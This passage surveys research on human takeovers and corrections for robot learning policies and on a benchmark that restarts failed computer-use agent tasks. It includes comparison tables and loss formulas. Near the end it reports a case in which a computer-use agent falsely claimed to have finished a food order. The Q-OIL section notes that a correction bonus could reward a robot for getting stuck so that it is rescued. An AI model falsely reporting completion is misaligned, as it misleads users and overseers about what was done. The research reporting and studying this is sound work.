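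The table gives success rates in percent. The hard versions vary the positions of the objects and the hand more widely. The researchers collected all the samples at standard difficulty, so the hard versions test whether the policy works in situations where nobody corrected it.

| Task | 50 demonstrations | 150 demonstrations | 50 + 100 corrections from whole runs | 50 + 100 corrections from clips | Seconds per correction, whole runs / clips |
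|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, standard | 49 | 50 | 67 | 72 | 20.5 / 12.5 |
| Pan, hard | 18 | 30 | 34 | 36 | |
| Drawer, standard | 87 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 17.4 / 9.7 |
| Drawer, hard | 53 | 79 | 92 | 86 | |
| Valve, standard | 84 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 19.0 / 10.1 |
| Valve, hard | 54 | 84 | 98 | 92 | |

Averaged over the six rows, 150 demonstrations give 72%, corrections from whole runs 81% and those from clips 80%. Clips beat whole runs by five points on the standard pan task, which is about the variation between random seeds. They trail by six points on both the hard drawer and the hard valve, which is several times larger than that variation. Zurbrügg and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who sees the whole run covers more kinds of failure.

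Each correction took about eight seconds less with clips than with whole runs. Video length explains only part of this, because three clips can total six seconds and a whole run lasts at most eight. Perhaps supervisors spent the rest of the extra time searching the run for the right moment, but the paper doesn't break the time down. The saving matters more when the methods are compared by time instead of by number of samples. Collecting 50 corrections per task from whole runs took about 47 minutes over the three tasks and led to an average success rate of 73%. Collecting 100 per task from clips took about 54 minutes and led to 80%. Demonstrations were 0.7 to 2.3 seconds quicker each than clip corrections, which is not enough to make up for their lower success rate.

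### Neither group of corrections came from live takeover

Both conditions in the *VR-DAgger* comparison are versions of rewind and correct, so the 40% saving is the advantage of one method of review over another. The clips came from finished runs. In the whole-run condition, the supervisor watched only failed episodes, and an episode can't be known to have failed until it is over. *VR-DAgger* calls this condition "human-in-the-loop", which suggests someone watching live, ready to take control. The system has a mode for that, but this comparison did not use it.

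A live overseer would also have had to watch the successful runs. The first drawer policy succeeded 87% of the time, so she would have watched nearly eight runs for each failure. At eight seconds a run, that could take up to a minute. A supervisor who saw only failures needed 17.4 seconds to find the place to correct and make the correction. The first pan policy failed about half the time, so watching it live would have added only one run per correction.

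The experiment supports the theoretical argument for collecting expert actions in states the policy reaches. Corrections trained better policies than the same number of demonstrations, even though nobody supplied the corrections live. But collecting them depended on the simulator, which can return the hand and the pan to their exact positions two seconds before the failure.

### Live takeovers compared with more demonstrations

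Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, used live takeovers on a pair of real robot arms. Their seven main tasks include folding a towel, sorting wooden plants into slots and packing a box with a lid. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations per task succeeded in 31% of attempts. Tang and Zhi then compared ten more full demonstrations with two kinds of takeover. In one, the operator decided when to take and return control, and in the other, software did. Each kind of takeover had two rounds. In each round, they collected corrections from five successful runs per task and then retrained the policy.

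The automatic gate stores successful runs. Five times a second, it looks for stored moments that resemble the current camera images and compares what the robot did then with what the policy now proposes. The gate hands control to the operator after two consecutive checks in which the images match poorly or the proposed actions differ too much from the stored ones. Tang and Zhi set both limits using six held-out demonstrations, so that about 5% of the scores from those demonstrations would fail each one. While the operator corrects the robot, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background. It regains control once two consecutive proposals pass stricter limits, which 30% of the scores from good demonstrations would fail.

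| Data added to the first 30 demonstrations | Average success | Added control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | |
| Ten full demonstrations | 56% | 466 s |
| Takeovers timed by the operator | 69% | 180 s |
| Takeovers timed by software | 80% | 123 s |

Automatic takeovers thus required about 74% less recorded control time than full demonstrations and produced a much better policy. Part of that saving may come from the slow pace of the ten extra demonstrations, which averaged 47 seconds each, compared with about 33 seconds for the original thirty. The paper doesn't explain the difference. At the original pace, the saving would have been about 62%.

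The results for individual tasks are less uniform. Takeovers timed by the operator did slightly worse than full demonstrations on three of the seven tasks, by four to eight percentage points. Each policy had only 25 attempts per task, so one attempt changes the success rate by four points. The largest gain was in packing the lidded box, where the first policy succeeded 8% of the time. Ten more demonstrations raised this to 60%, while the two kinds of takeover raised it to 92% and 100%.

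Tang and Zhi think operators do worse than the gate because they return control late, so their recordings include stretches that the policy could already handle. This is plausible, since operators used more control time than the gate on six of the seven tasks. But the gate also triggered takeovers at different moments, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Tang and Zhi also ran a smaller test of the switching itself, on one task with one kind of disturbance. They moved the box five centimetres in ten runs and left it alone in another ten. The gate called the operator after every resulting failed grasp, returned control at the right point each time and never interrupted an undisturbed run.

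Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, found savings of a similar size with the operator choosing when to take over. They built a small tabletop arm that follows the robot's movements until the operator takes over. They started with 20 or 25 demonstrations and added an equal number of samples, which were either full demonstrations or clips recorded only from the moment of takeover.

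| Task | Collection time, demonstrations | Collection time, takeover clips | Success, demonstrations | Success, takeover clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can (simulated) | 502 s | 190 s | 64% | 72% |
| Fitting a nut (simulated) | 714 s | 313 s | 46% | 56% |
| Sorting cubes | 1,233 s | 253 s | 40% | 64% |
| Putting a disc on a pole | 474 s | 227 s | 60% | 86% |

The clips took between 52% and 79% less time. Yan and colleagues also repeated the two real tasks with other controls. On the disc task, corrections brought the policy to 66% when made with a keyboard, 74% with a virtual-reality controller, and 86% with the team's own device. The keyboard result was only six points above full demonstrations and 20 points below the team's device, so a laboratory with an awkward interface could easily conclude that takeovers are hardly worth collecting.

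The controls matter because an operator may get only one chance to make a correction on real hardware. If the operator drops the disc during a demonstration, the team can discard the recording and start again, but nobody can reliably reproduce the odd state in which a policy got stuck. With the default settings, operators placed the disc in about 40% of their own attempts. Yan and colleagues then changed the scaling so that the robot moved half as far as the operator's hand instead of twice as far. The sideways error during alignment fell from 6.5 to 2.4 millimetres.

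Ai and colleagues, whose procedure for switching control on two robots was described earlier, made the widest comparison of takeovers with demonstrations. On eight simulated and real tasks, they added either 100 demonstrations or 100 runs with takeovers, spread over four rounds. Demonstrations raised the average success rate from the first policies' 26% to 58%, and takeovers raised it to 94%. On a simulated task of opening a fridge and picking up a radio, more demonstrations lowered success from 40% to 30%, while takeovers raised it to 90%. The operator controlled the robot throughout each demonstration but for only part of each corrected run, so equal numbers of runs did not require equal work.

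Retraining between rounds accounts for part of that gain. On the two simulated tasks, Ai and colleagues also collected 100 corrected runs in one batch, without updating the first policy. The four-round schedule did better by 4 and 10 percentage points, because later corrections addressed mistakes that the improved policy still made.

### Correcting a real robot after the run

A real robot can't be rewound, so a team that reviews a run before correcting it has to start the correction from a different state. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) describes a common solution in which operators watch a policy to learn which starting arrangements make it fail, then record new demonstrations from similar arrangements. According to the paper, this can lose information about timing, and the new demonstrations may have little in common with what the policy was doing. The paper compares this procedure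 with live takeover on tasks that involve pushing against surfaces. The comparison changes two things at once, because the operator in the review procedure acts later and starts from a different state.

Another solution is to start the correction where the robot stopped. In *PACER* (2026), where a robot takes computers apart, the policy finishes its attempt without interruption. If the attempt ends in a failure or a near miss, the operator immediately corrects the robot from that final state, unless the situation is unsafe or unclear. Nobody has to reconstruct an earlier state or judge when to interrupt. But the correction begins at the greatest possible takeover depth, after all the consequences of the error have built up.

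*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines live takeover with a second attempt from the beginning. A robot arm had to insert a marker into a holder, put a nut on a peg and press a rope into two clips. When the policy went wrong, the operator took over and finished the task. If the takeover showed only how to recover, for example by picking up a dropped marker, the operator could put the objects back in their original positions and demonstrate the whole task. This second demonstration, which Ankile and colleagues call counterfactual, shows how to avoid the mistake, like the rewound correction in the sales example.

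These counterfactual demonstrations helped most in the early rounds. After one round on the marker task, the policy trained with them succeeded in 38% of tests, compared with 14% for the policy trained without them. After two rounds the rates were nearly equal, at 47% and 48%. On the nut task, the policy trained with counterfactual demonstrations led by 6 points after one round and 14 after two, but the two performed similarly in later rounds. Each counterfactual demonstration replaced one of the round's ordinary supervised runs, so both policies had the same number of runs. But a full demonstration contains much more human movement than a short correction, so the early advantage may come partly from the amount of data and not only from the starting point.

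*Mulligan* also uses finished runs to decide which new runs to supervise. Between rounds of collection, the policy makes 50 attempts without help. The operator then starts some of the next supervised runs from the exact arrangements in which it failed, and the rest from untried arrangements. This works because failures cluster around certain starting positions. One simulated policy succeeded 86% of the time, and the hardest quarter of its starting positions accounted for 95% of its failures. An operator who chose positions at random would spend most of the time watching the robot succeed. With the training method held fixed, Ankile and colleagues' way of choosing and demonstrating runs raised success by an average of 12 points on the marker task, 11 on the nut and 6 on the rope.

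### How the workload changes over rounds

If takeovers improve the policy, people should have to take over less as training continues. Across Ai and colleagues' eight tasks, takeovers per run fell by 63% and time under human control fell by 72% between the first round and the fourth. The remaining takeovers mostly happened at a few difficult moments, such as lifting a basket with both grippers.

Ai and colleagues tested whether this depends on the person by asking three operators with different amounts of experience to train policies for hanging a mug on a rack. Each operator supervised three rounds of 25 runs, making 225 runs in all across the three operators. The published figures are cumulative, so the share after round three includes the first two rounds.

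| Operator | Intervention share after round one | Cumulative share after round three | Estimated average for rounds two and three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | 10% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | 13% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | 14% |

The letters are arbitrary, and the last column assumes that all runs were equally long. On that assumption, the operators' shares of control time ended up much closer together than they began. In the first round, operator B controlled the robot for about twice the share of time that the others did on the same task. That difference is larger than the improvement A or C achieved over the whole study. Operator B's share may have fallen because the policy improved, but also because B learned to leave the robot alone.

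*Mulligan* provides a longer record, with up to five rounds of takeovers on each task. According to its frame counts, the operator's share of control fell from about 24% to 9% on the marker task and from 36% to 9% on the nut task, but only from 44% to 39% on the rope task. The final policies succeeded unaided in 76% of tests on the marker task, 72% on the nut task and 34% on the rope task. The operator's workload therefore fell substantially only on the tasks where the policy became reliable. The control shares exclude the counterfactual demonstrations, which the operator performed from start to finish.

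While the policies were still learning, operator and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 supervised runs, and at least 90% in every round. In the last round on the rope task, they completed all 88 runs, although the policy alone would have failed most of them. A parallel set of runs with random starting positions also reached 98%, so the high completion rate comes from live takeover in general, not from *Mulligan*'s choice of starting positions. Most failures came from mistakes the operator could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

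The same runs are a poor record of what the policy gets wrong. Ankile and colleagues point out that operators step in before a mistake becomes irrecoverable, so some takeovers interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Counting each takeover as a failure would overestimate how often the policy fails, so they measured success in separate runs without any help.

### Time in control and time spent watching

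Most of the savings in these experiments are in *control time*, when a person is moving the robot. An operator's working time also includes *watching time*, when the policy is in control and the person has to be ready to take over, and time spent resetting objects and repeating failed recordings. In a full demonstration, the operator controls the robot from start to finish, so there is no watching time to leave out.

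In the mug study, which used live takeovers, the operators spent most of their time watching. A run lasted about 23 seconds, so 75 runs took about 29 minutes. The three operators were in control for 12% to 20% of that time, or between three and a half and six minutes, and watched for the remaining 23 to 25 minutes. By the end, 40% to 55% of the runs had needed no takeover, but the operators had watched those too.

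A similar estimate reduces the 74% saving in *AutoIntervene*. Its takeover data came from ten successful runs per task. If each run took about as long as a demonstration, between 33 and 47 seconds, the operator had to be present for between five and a half and eight minutes. Ten full demonstrations took just under eight minutes, so the saving in operator presence is between zero and 30%. The takeover data still produced a better policy, which is the stronger argument for takeovers in this experiment. The automatic gate could also let the operator do something else until a takeover is needed, but Tang and Zhi did not test whether an operator could look away and still respond in time.

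The times in the Human-Robot Copilot study probably also leave out time spent watching the policy. On the cube task, 25 takeover clips took 253 seconds, or about ten seconds each, and a full demonstration took 49 seconds. Ten seconds is hardly enough to watch the policy sort cubes until it makes a mistake and then correct it. *VR-DAgger* is an exception because its times include looking for the place to correct, so review adds to them.

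Recorded time can also understate the work that demonstrations take. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), one operator used virtual reality to guide a simulated copy of a robot past obstacles. The operator needed 230 attempts and 35 minutes to produce ten acceptable demonstrations. Each lasted four to five seconds, so the finished data set contains at most 50 seconds of movement, about 2% of the operator's time. A fair comparison would count rejected attempts for both methods.

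*REVOLVE* (2026) reports human time across whole deployments. With a person in the loop, 400 robot runs required 2.67 hours of human effort, or 24 seconds per run. When a vision-language model watched the runs and triggered corrections automatically, people spent 0.13 hours, or about one second per run, mainly on rare anomalies. Automation replaced both the watching and the person's corrections, so the difference isn't purely time spent paying attention. It is still much more time than a faster takeover device could save.

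The balance between watching and control would probably shift further on long tasks. Runs in *VR-DAgger* end after eight seconds, demonstrations in *Mulligan* typically take 10 to 19 seconds, and even the household tasks of Ai and colleagues average less than a minute and a half. A person can stay alert that long, and a failure usually comes soon after its cause. Watching three short clips instead of a full hour-long run would save nearly an hour, but a two-second window around a moment of uncertainty would be much less likely to contain the original mistake.

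The people in these experiments were also unusually well prepared. Ankile and colleagues state that the lead author, who designed the method and built the equipment, collected most of the demonstrations and corrections himself. He did not know which policy he was supervising, which guards against favouritism, but he was still not a typical operator. Ai and colleagues had three operators, whose first-round shares already differed by a factor of two.

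## Robot experiments on what to learn from takeover data

HG-DAgger trains a robot to copy everything the operator does. It doesn't use the robot's own actions, or what the robot was about to do when the operator stepped in. Roboticists have questioned all three choices, and their results don't always agree.

### Whether to copy the robot's own steps

The older alternative is Intervention Weighted Regression, from Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues' *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). They worry that a policy retrained only on corrections may behave quite differently from the last one and make new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. Training on the robot's own steps as well keeps the policy close to its old behaviour, so it still reaches the points where corrections can help.

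But the robot's steps usually outnumber the corrections. The method therefore draws equal numbers of examples from each and adds the two errors:

loss = average error on the operator's steps + average error on the robot's steps

The live version of the sales example has 60 agent steps and five human ones, so each human step would count 12 times as much as an agent step. The agent would still be trained to copy the click on the 2024 contract, but only as one of the 60 agent steps. Mandlekar and colleagues expect the extra weight to go to the steps that matter most, because people tend to take over at bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements works.

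The experiments used simulated robots, with one operator threading a rod through a ring and three loading a coffee machine. Each policy started from 30 demonstrations. The operators then added either more demonstrations or three rounds of corrections, with about the same number of human-controlled steps in total.

| Training data | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
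| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Corrections and robot's steps, no extra weight | 74.7% | Not tested |
| Corrections and robot's steps, equal weight | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Each method collected its own corrections, so the better policies might have had better data. To check, Mandlekar and colleagues trained all three correction methods on each of the three final threading data sets. On average, corrections alone gave 76%, adding the robot's steps gave 80%, and weighting the two equally gave 86%. The weighting therefore mattered at least as much as keeping the robot's steps. These figures use the best version of each policy saved during training, which inflates them.

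In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a real two-armed mobile robot that had to fold a cardboard box and put a jacket on a hanger. They trained their first policy on data from people doing the tasks while wearing sensors and grippers like the robot's. It completed only 7% of the work on average, with partial credit for each stage. An operator then corrected the robot until there were 60 successful runs per task, and did the same again after retraining.

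Policies trained on the complete corrected runs reached 51% after the first round and 80% after the second. Policies trained only on the operator's segments reached 47% and 70%. The robot's own steps may also have helped here because the wearable sensors record how a person moves but not the commands a robot would need to press cardboard into place, so all the robot data adds information missing from the original demonstrations. Training on the complete robot runs without the original demonstrations still gave 73%.

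### Replacing old actions with newer ones

*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) found in five simulated tasks that copying the robot can also do harm. The baseline policy learns only from corrections. It plans 16 actions at a time and discards any stretch of 16 unless the teacher took every action in it. The table shows the effect of adding other data, averaged over the five tasks. In the first column, every method trained on the same recordings, and in the second, each collected its own.

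| Added to the complete corrections | Same recordings | Own recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Partial corrections | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| Partial corrections and all the robot's actions | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| Partial corrections and the robot's actions from successful runs | 89.3% | 83.3% |
| Partial corrections and newer policies' actions, copied exactly | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| Partial corrections and newer policies' actions, with a tolerance | 97.0% | 94.7% |

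The third row is their version of Intervention Weighted Regression, which lowered success by 12 to 18 points. The quality of the robot's steps may explain why this result differs from the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues kept only successful runs, and Mandlekar and colleagues began with policies that succeeded more than half the time. The recordings here include runs by much weaker early policies, and using only the successful runs recovered most of the loss.

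The last row is the method that Li, Della Santina and Kober propose, which keeps the old observations but replaces the actions. Suppose a robot recorded its fifth run, and 15 newer versions of the policy now exist. The software runs each newer version on the old camera images and compares the actions they produce. If the actions agree closely, the latest version's action becomes the new label. If they disagree, the software drops that step and the rest of the planned sequence.

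Successive policies can agree on a wrong label, so the method accepts any action that is no farther from the new label than the robot's original action was. If the robot moved its gripper three centimetres to the left and the latest policy would move it only one, anything within two centimetres of the new position is acceptable. On a three-part assembly task, success fell from 99% to 10% without the agreement test, and to 36% when the policy had to match the new labels almost exactly.

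The teacher in these simulations was a program that could always supply the best action. On a real robot with a human teacher, the task was to pick two tomatoes from a plant. The baseline succeeded in 40% of 20 attempts, adding partial corrections raised this to 60%, and adding the relabelled steps raised it to 80%. Half of the improvement came from human actions that the baseline had discarded. The other half came from relabelling, which required no further human supervision, so a developer could apply it to old recordings.

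### Taking over before the error

The robot's plans can also serve as examples of what not to do. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* with a method called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop). The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path over the real workspace. The headset shows the next 30 actions, or a second and a half of movement, and the policy replans every ten actions.

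In one task the robot puts a pot on a stove, places a carrot in it and closes the lid. If the preview shows the gripper heading for the pot before it has picked up the carrot, the operator holds down a trigger to take control before the robot moves that way. The policy keeps planning from wherever the operator moves the robot, and the headset keeps showing its plans. The operator releases the trigger when a plan looks right.

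Each plan that the operator saw during the takeover and did not accept becomes a *rejected* sequence. The software pairs it with the 30 actions that the robot executed from the same moment. In a takeover lasting 40 actions, for example, the policy might make plans at actions 0, 10, 20 and 30. The operator hands back control after seeing the last plan, so it counts as accepted, and the other three each form a pair. The third pair covers actions 20 to 49, including ten that the policy carried out after the handback.

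This is the difference between the "proposed" and "executed" columns in the sales example's log, except that here new proposals continue throughout the correction. Both sequences start from the same physical state, so neither begins in an easier situation.

Training then makes the policy favour the executed sequence, *A⁺*, over the rejected one, *A⁻*. Let *ℓ(A)* be the policy's ordinary imitation loss on a sequence *A*. This loss is low when the policy is likely to produce *A*.

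Δ = ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)

preference loss = −log σ(βΔ)

total loss = imitation loss on the original demonstrations + λ × preference loss

*σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *β* controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference, and *λ* sets how much the preferences count. With *β* = 1, the preference loss is 0.69 when the two sequences have the same imitation loss. It drops to 0.13 if the correction's imitation loss is lower by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is higher by 2.

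This loss depends only on how much more likely the policy is to produce the correction than the rejected plan, so the policy can reduce it by making the rejected plan less likely without making the correction much more likely. The first term limits this problem by keeping the policy close to the original demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on four real tasks with two kinds of policy. The first, a diffusion policy, generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. The second, X-VLA, is a pretrained *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. For each task and each number of starting demonstrations, an operator recorded five runs with corrections.

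| Policy | Before corrections | HG-DAgger | PHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 30.0% | 44.0% | 70.3% |
| X-VLA | 31.6% | 57.8% | 76.9% |

### Earlier takeover or a better loss?

In this comparison, PHIL differed from HG-DAgger by using the new loss and by taking corrections from an operator with a preview. HG-DAgger's operator watched the robot directly and stepped in when an error happened or looked likely. Jiang and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences with the diffusion policy, using the smallest number of demonstrations for each task.

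| Training method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | Without preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| HG-DAgger | With preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference loss | Without preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference loss | With preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
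| Preference loss | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Neither change helped much by itself. With ordinary copying, the preview raised average success from 37% to 40%, a small difference given 100 attempts per average. On corrections made without a preview, the new loss did slightly worse than copying. Combining the preview and the new loss raised average success to 54%.

A plausible reason is that an operator with a preview can reject a plan because of where it leads. Without a preview, the operator may start correcting only after the error, in which case the "preferred" sequence shows how to recover. Teaching a policy to prefer that recovery to its own plan is less obviously useful.

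The mixed condition combined two runs recorded with the preview and three without. Ordinary copying reached 52% on this mixture, almost as much as PHIL, without needing any rejected plans. The policy trained with the preference loss fell to 12%, below the policy that had received no corrections. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this drop. Perhaps the two kinds of correction conflict in similar-looking states, so training penalizes in one pair what it rewards in another. A team using this loss would have to be careful about adding older takeover recordings to its data.

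The preview had a clearer effect on *how* policies succeeded. Jiang and colleagues counted needless recoveries, where the robot makes a recovery movement although nothing has gone wrong, such as backing away from a good grasp and trying again. HG-DAgger policies that had learned from corrections without a preview made 214 of these movements in 120 successful runs, almost two per run. Policies that had learned from corrections with a preview made 21, about one for every six runs.

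Needless recoveries were also less common when the policy was trained on more demonstrations. Without the preview, there were 92 needless recoveries with the smallest number of demonstrations for each task and 48 with the largest. Corrections made up a smaller share of the training data when there were more demonstrations, which fits the idea that policies imitate recoveries too often when their training data contains too many of them.

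### Recovering on purpose

A recovery is wasteful only when nothing has gone wrong. In a long task something usually does, and Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, deliberately collect more recoveries. When their robot seems about to fail, the operator follows two rules:

1. Move the robot back to a familiar state, and then complete the current part of the task.
2. End the run there.

To help with the first rule, a display marks where the grippers spent most of their time in the original demonstrations. In the sales example, the overseer would clear the old figures, return to the list of contracts and open the 2025 one, rather than repair the spreadsheet cell by cell.

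The rule relies on recovery being easier to learn than the task itself. Putting a shirt collar over a hanger takes precision, but there are many acceptable ways to move the hanger back above the shirt. Recovery lets the robot succeed more often without getting any better at the collar. If each attempt at the collar succeeds 60% of the time and the robot recovers from 90% of its failures, its chance of success is 60% with one attempt, 82% with up to two and 89% with up to three.

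Hu, Wu and colleagues give a different reason for ending the run. The robot would start the rest of the task from a situation the operator had helped create, which may not be the kind the policy reaches alone. In a simulated assembly task, stopping early made better use of the same amount of data than letting the robot continue. The rule makes sense in a laboratory, but a sales office still needs the quote to be sent.

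Their training data also include some of the robot's own actions, but not all of them. They keep a run by the policy if it completed the whole task without help, and from interrupted runs they keep only the operator's part.

Their policy succeeded at hanging a shirt 78% of the time with five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two used different robots and policies, so the almost 18-fold difference in data doesn't measure the value of the rules. In the team's own laboratory, the method was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations on the same task, and it also outperformed HG-DAgger.

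Across rounds of training, policies that made more recoveries also succeeded more often. That doesn't prove that the recoveries caused the success, because each round also added more data of every kind. Jiang and colleagues' experiment offers some support for a causal link: with ordinary copying, a mix of early and late corrections beat either kind alone on all four tasks. A policy apparently benefits from seeing both how to avoid trouble and how to get out of it, provided that recoveries don't dominate the data.

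### How good the corrections are

All these methods treat the operator's actions as good, but many of the corrections in *Q-OIL* were no better than the robot's own choice. The participants, who had experience controlling robots remotely, supervised three simulated tasks while the robot learned. The researchers judged each action with a value function from a separate policy that had already mastered the task. A value function estimates how much success to expect from a given state.

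By this estimate, the robot was 3.2 times as many steps from the goal after a correcting action as it would have been after the best available action. In full demonstrations by people, the ratio was 1.9. About 30% of the correction segments left the robot further from success than when they began. Some of the people making corrections may have had a different solution in mind, such as grasping an object from the right when the reference policy would grasp it from the left. But a learner that copies both approaches can end up with an awkward mixture.

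The participants also tended to intervene after the robot had made little progress for a while, rather than in response to one especially bad action. A model based on the previous nine steps detected 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for one based only on the latest action, but only 18% of the nine-step model's alarms coincided with a real takeover. The timing of the takeovers is a problem for RLIF, which penalizes the last action before a takeover. In a later test with four human supervisors, RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed.

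To address this, the researchers treat corrections as suggestions. During reinforcement learning, the robot receives a small bonus for actions like the ones the human took, and the policy copies those actions only weakly. If a correction doesn't help complete the task, the ordinary reward for completing it can outweigh the correction's influence.

The bonus could teach the robot to get stuck in order to be rescued, because reinforcement learning passes credit back to earlier steps. With a bonus of 0.025 per step and the 1% discount used in the simulations, a ten-step correction would add about 0.24 to the value of the action just before it, compared with a value of 1 for success.

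*Q-OIL* avoids this by training two value functions. One learns only from the task reward. The other guides the policy, and its target is

task reward + b (if a human acted) + γ × the first function's value for the next state

where *γ* is the discount. The next state's value contains no bonus, so the credit stays with the human's actions and does not reach the mistake that came before. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus also has less influence on training.

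The researchers compared this with the same kind of reinforcement learning without the bonus, on two tasks for a real two-armed robot. Both versions copied human actions weakly. The robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of attempts with the bonus and 30% without it, though these rates come from only ten attempts each. People also had to intervene less with the bonus, controlling 18% of the training steps instead of 25% on the bottle task and 11% instead of 24% on the coffee task.

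How much this caution helps depends on the supervisor's skill. HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated supervisor always succeeded at the task. *Q-OIL*'s lead was largest when the supervisor could complete the tasks only about half the time. A developer with a few skilled operators may therefore do well with plain copying, but one who collects corrections from many ordinary users probably shouldn't rely on it.

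### Combining takeovers with end-of-run scores

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains on demonstrations, corrected runs and unassisted runs. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use it to improve a vision-language-action (VLA) model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The method combines takeover with review, since operators can intervene during a run and someone records after every run whether it succeeded.

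RECAP turns these end-of-run verdicts into scores for individual actions. It first trains a value function to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. The prediction is much worse when failure is likely. It then compares predictions a few steps apart:

advantage = −(steps taken) + (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after)

If the function predicts 60 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 45, the advantage is −10 + 60 − 45 = 5, because the robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten steps. If the second prediction is 65 instead, the advantage is −15, and something has probably gone wrong.

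The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each with a short text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive label, to prompt the policy for the kind of action that made good progress. This is another way to use the robot's own steps. The policy can learn from a mistake without being taught to repeat it, as long as the value function detects the mistake. In the sales example, it would have to detect from the screen that the wrong year's contract was open.

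Corrections are an exception, because RECAP labels them positive whatever their score. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. The *Q-OIL* results suggest this is a strong assumption, though Physical Intelligence used expert operators rather than the general public.

The final policies more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on espresso and on a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

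The main comparisons don't show how much of this came from takeovers, because none of them tests RECAP without the corrections. They compare the final policy with earlier models, a version tuned only on demonstrations, and two other training algorithms that used the same robot data. Amin and colleagues give corrections a limited role, mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They say that an intervention disrupts the run, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for overall speed. If they are right about speed, much of the gain in tasks per hour probably came from the finished runs that people scored.

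## Tests that restart failed computer tasks from the middle

Failed computer tasks are easier to rewind than robot runs, which makes them useful for testing takeovers. For CUA-Recovery, the October 2026 benchmark that supplied the proportions of the sales example, Hu and colleagues collected failed runs from six computer-use agents and found the root-cause step in each. They restored the state at that step or up to 25 steps later, and always had an AI agent continue from there. The results therefore show how hard these states are for a model, and a person might do much better or worse.

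### How ReRail finds the wrong step

Hu and colleagues' software, ReRail, builds tasks with known correct values at every stage, because an ordinary log records what an agent did but not what it should have done. ReRail starts from MyPCBench, a set of 184 tasks on the simulated computer of a fictional office worker. A language model turns each task into a graph of operations, such as looking up a price or writing a total. A program then carries out the graph on a fresh copy of the computer and records every value it produces and every entry it changes. Hu and colleagues call this record the *gold lineage*, and they obtained a valid one for 135 of the 184 tasks.

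ReRail then joins tasks into longer workflows. If one task produces a value that another task's instruction states, ReRail removes the value from the instruction, so the agent has to find it by doing the first task. A mistake in the first task can carry over into the second. The median workflow combines three tasks and has 22 operations.

For the sales example, with invented prices, the comparison might look like this.

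| Part of the task | Correct value | Value in the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 2025 | 2024, opened at step 12 |
| Unit price | $50 | $45, copied at step 13 |
| Price of 100 units | $5,000 | $4,500, calculated by step 28 |

The total is wrong because the unit price comes from the wrong contract. Step 12 is therefore the earliest departure that the agent never reversed.

The method has gaps. Hu and colleagues tested their checks by deliberately changing values and rerunning the workflows, and the checks missed about a third of the 17,857 changes. They kept only workflows that caught at least half of the changes. ReRail also discards failures whose root cause it can't resolve, so the failures it keeps probably have clearer causes than failures in general. The agreement figures for the human annotators, between 89% and 99%, concern whether a run completed the task, not which step went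 wrong.

ReRail then restores states by replaying recorded actions. The replay needs no language model, and a shared action format lets one agent continue another's run. Before the replay, experts repair any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each restored history contains exactly one root cause, although failures outside the benchmark often have several.

### A food order that failed at step 3

In one task, the user asks for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain, which the agent can only identify by looking at his past orders. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed to open the order history at step 3 and relied on that mistake in the rest of its work. The error delay was 40 steps, because the error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

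Hu and colleagues gave the state at step 3 to ReRail-35B-A3B, a smaller model they had trained to recover from errors. It detected the problem and completed the order. A takeover at step 28 would have been harder. The agents in these tests receive only the 20 most recent screenshots, so those would no longer have included the failed attempt to open the history, and the first explicit sign of the problem would still have been 15 steps away.

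### How long errors stay hidden

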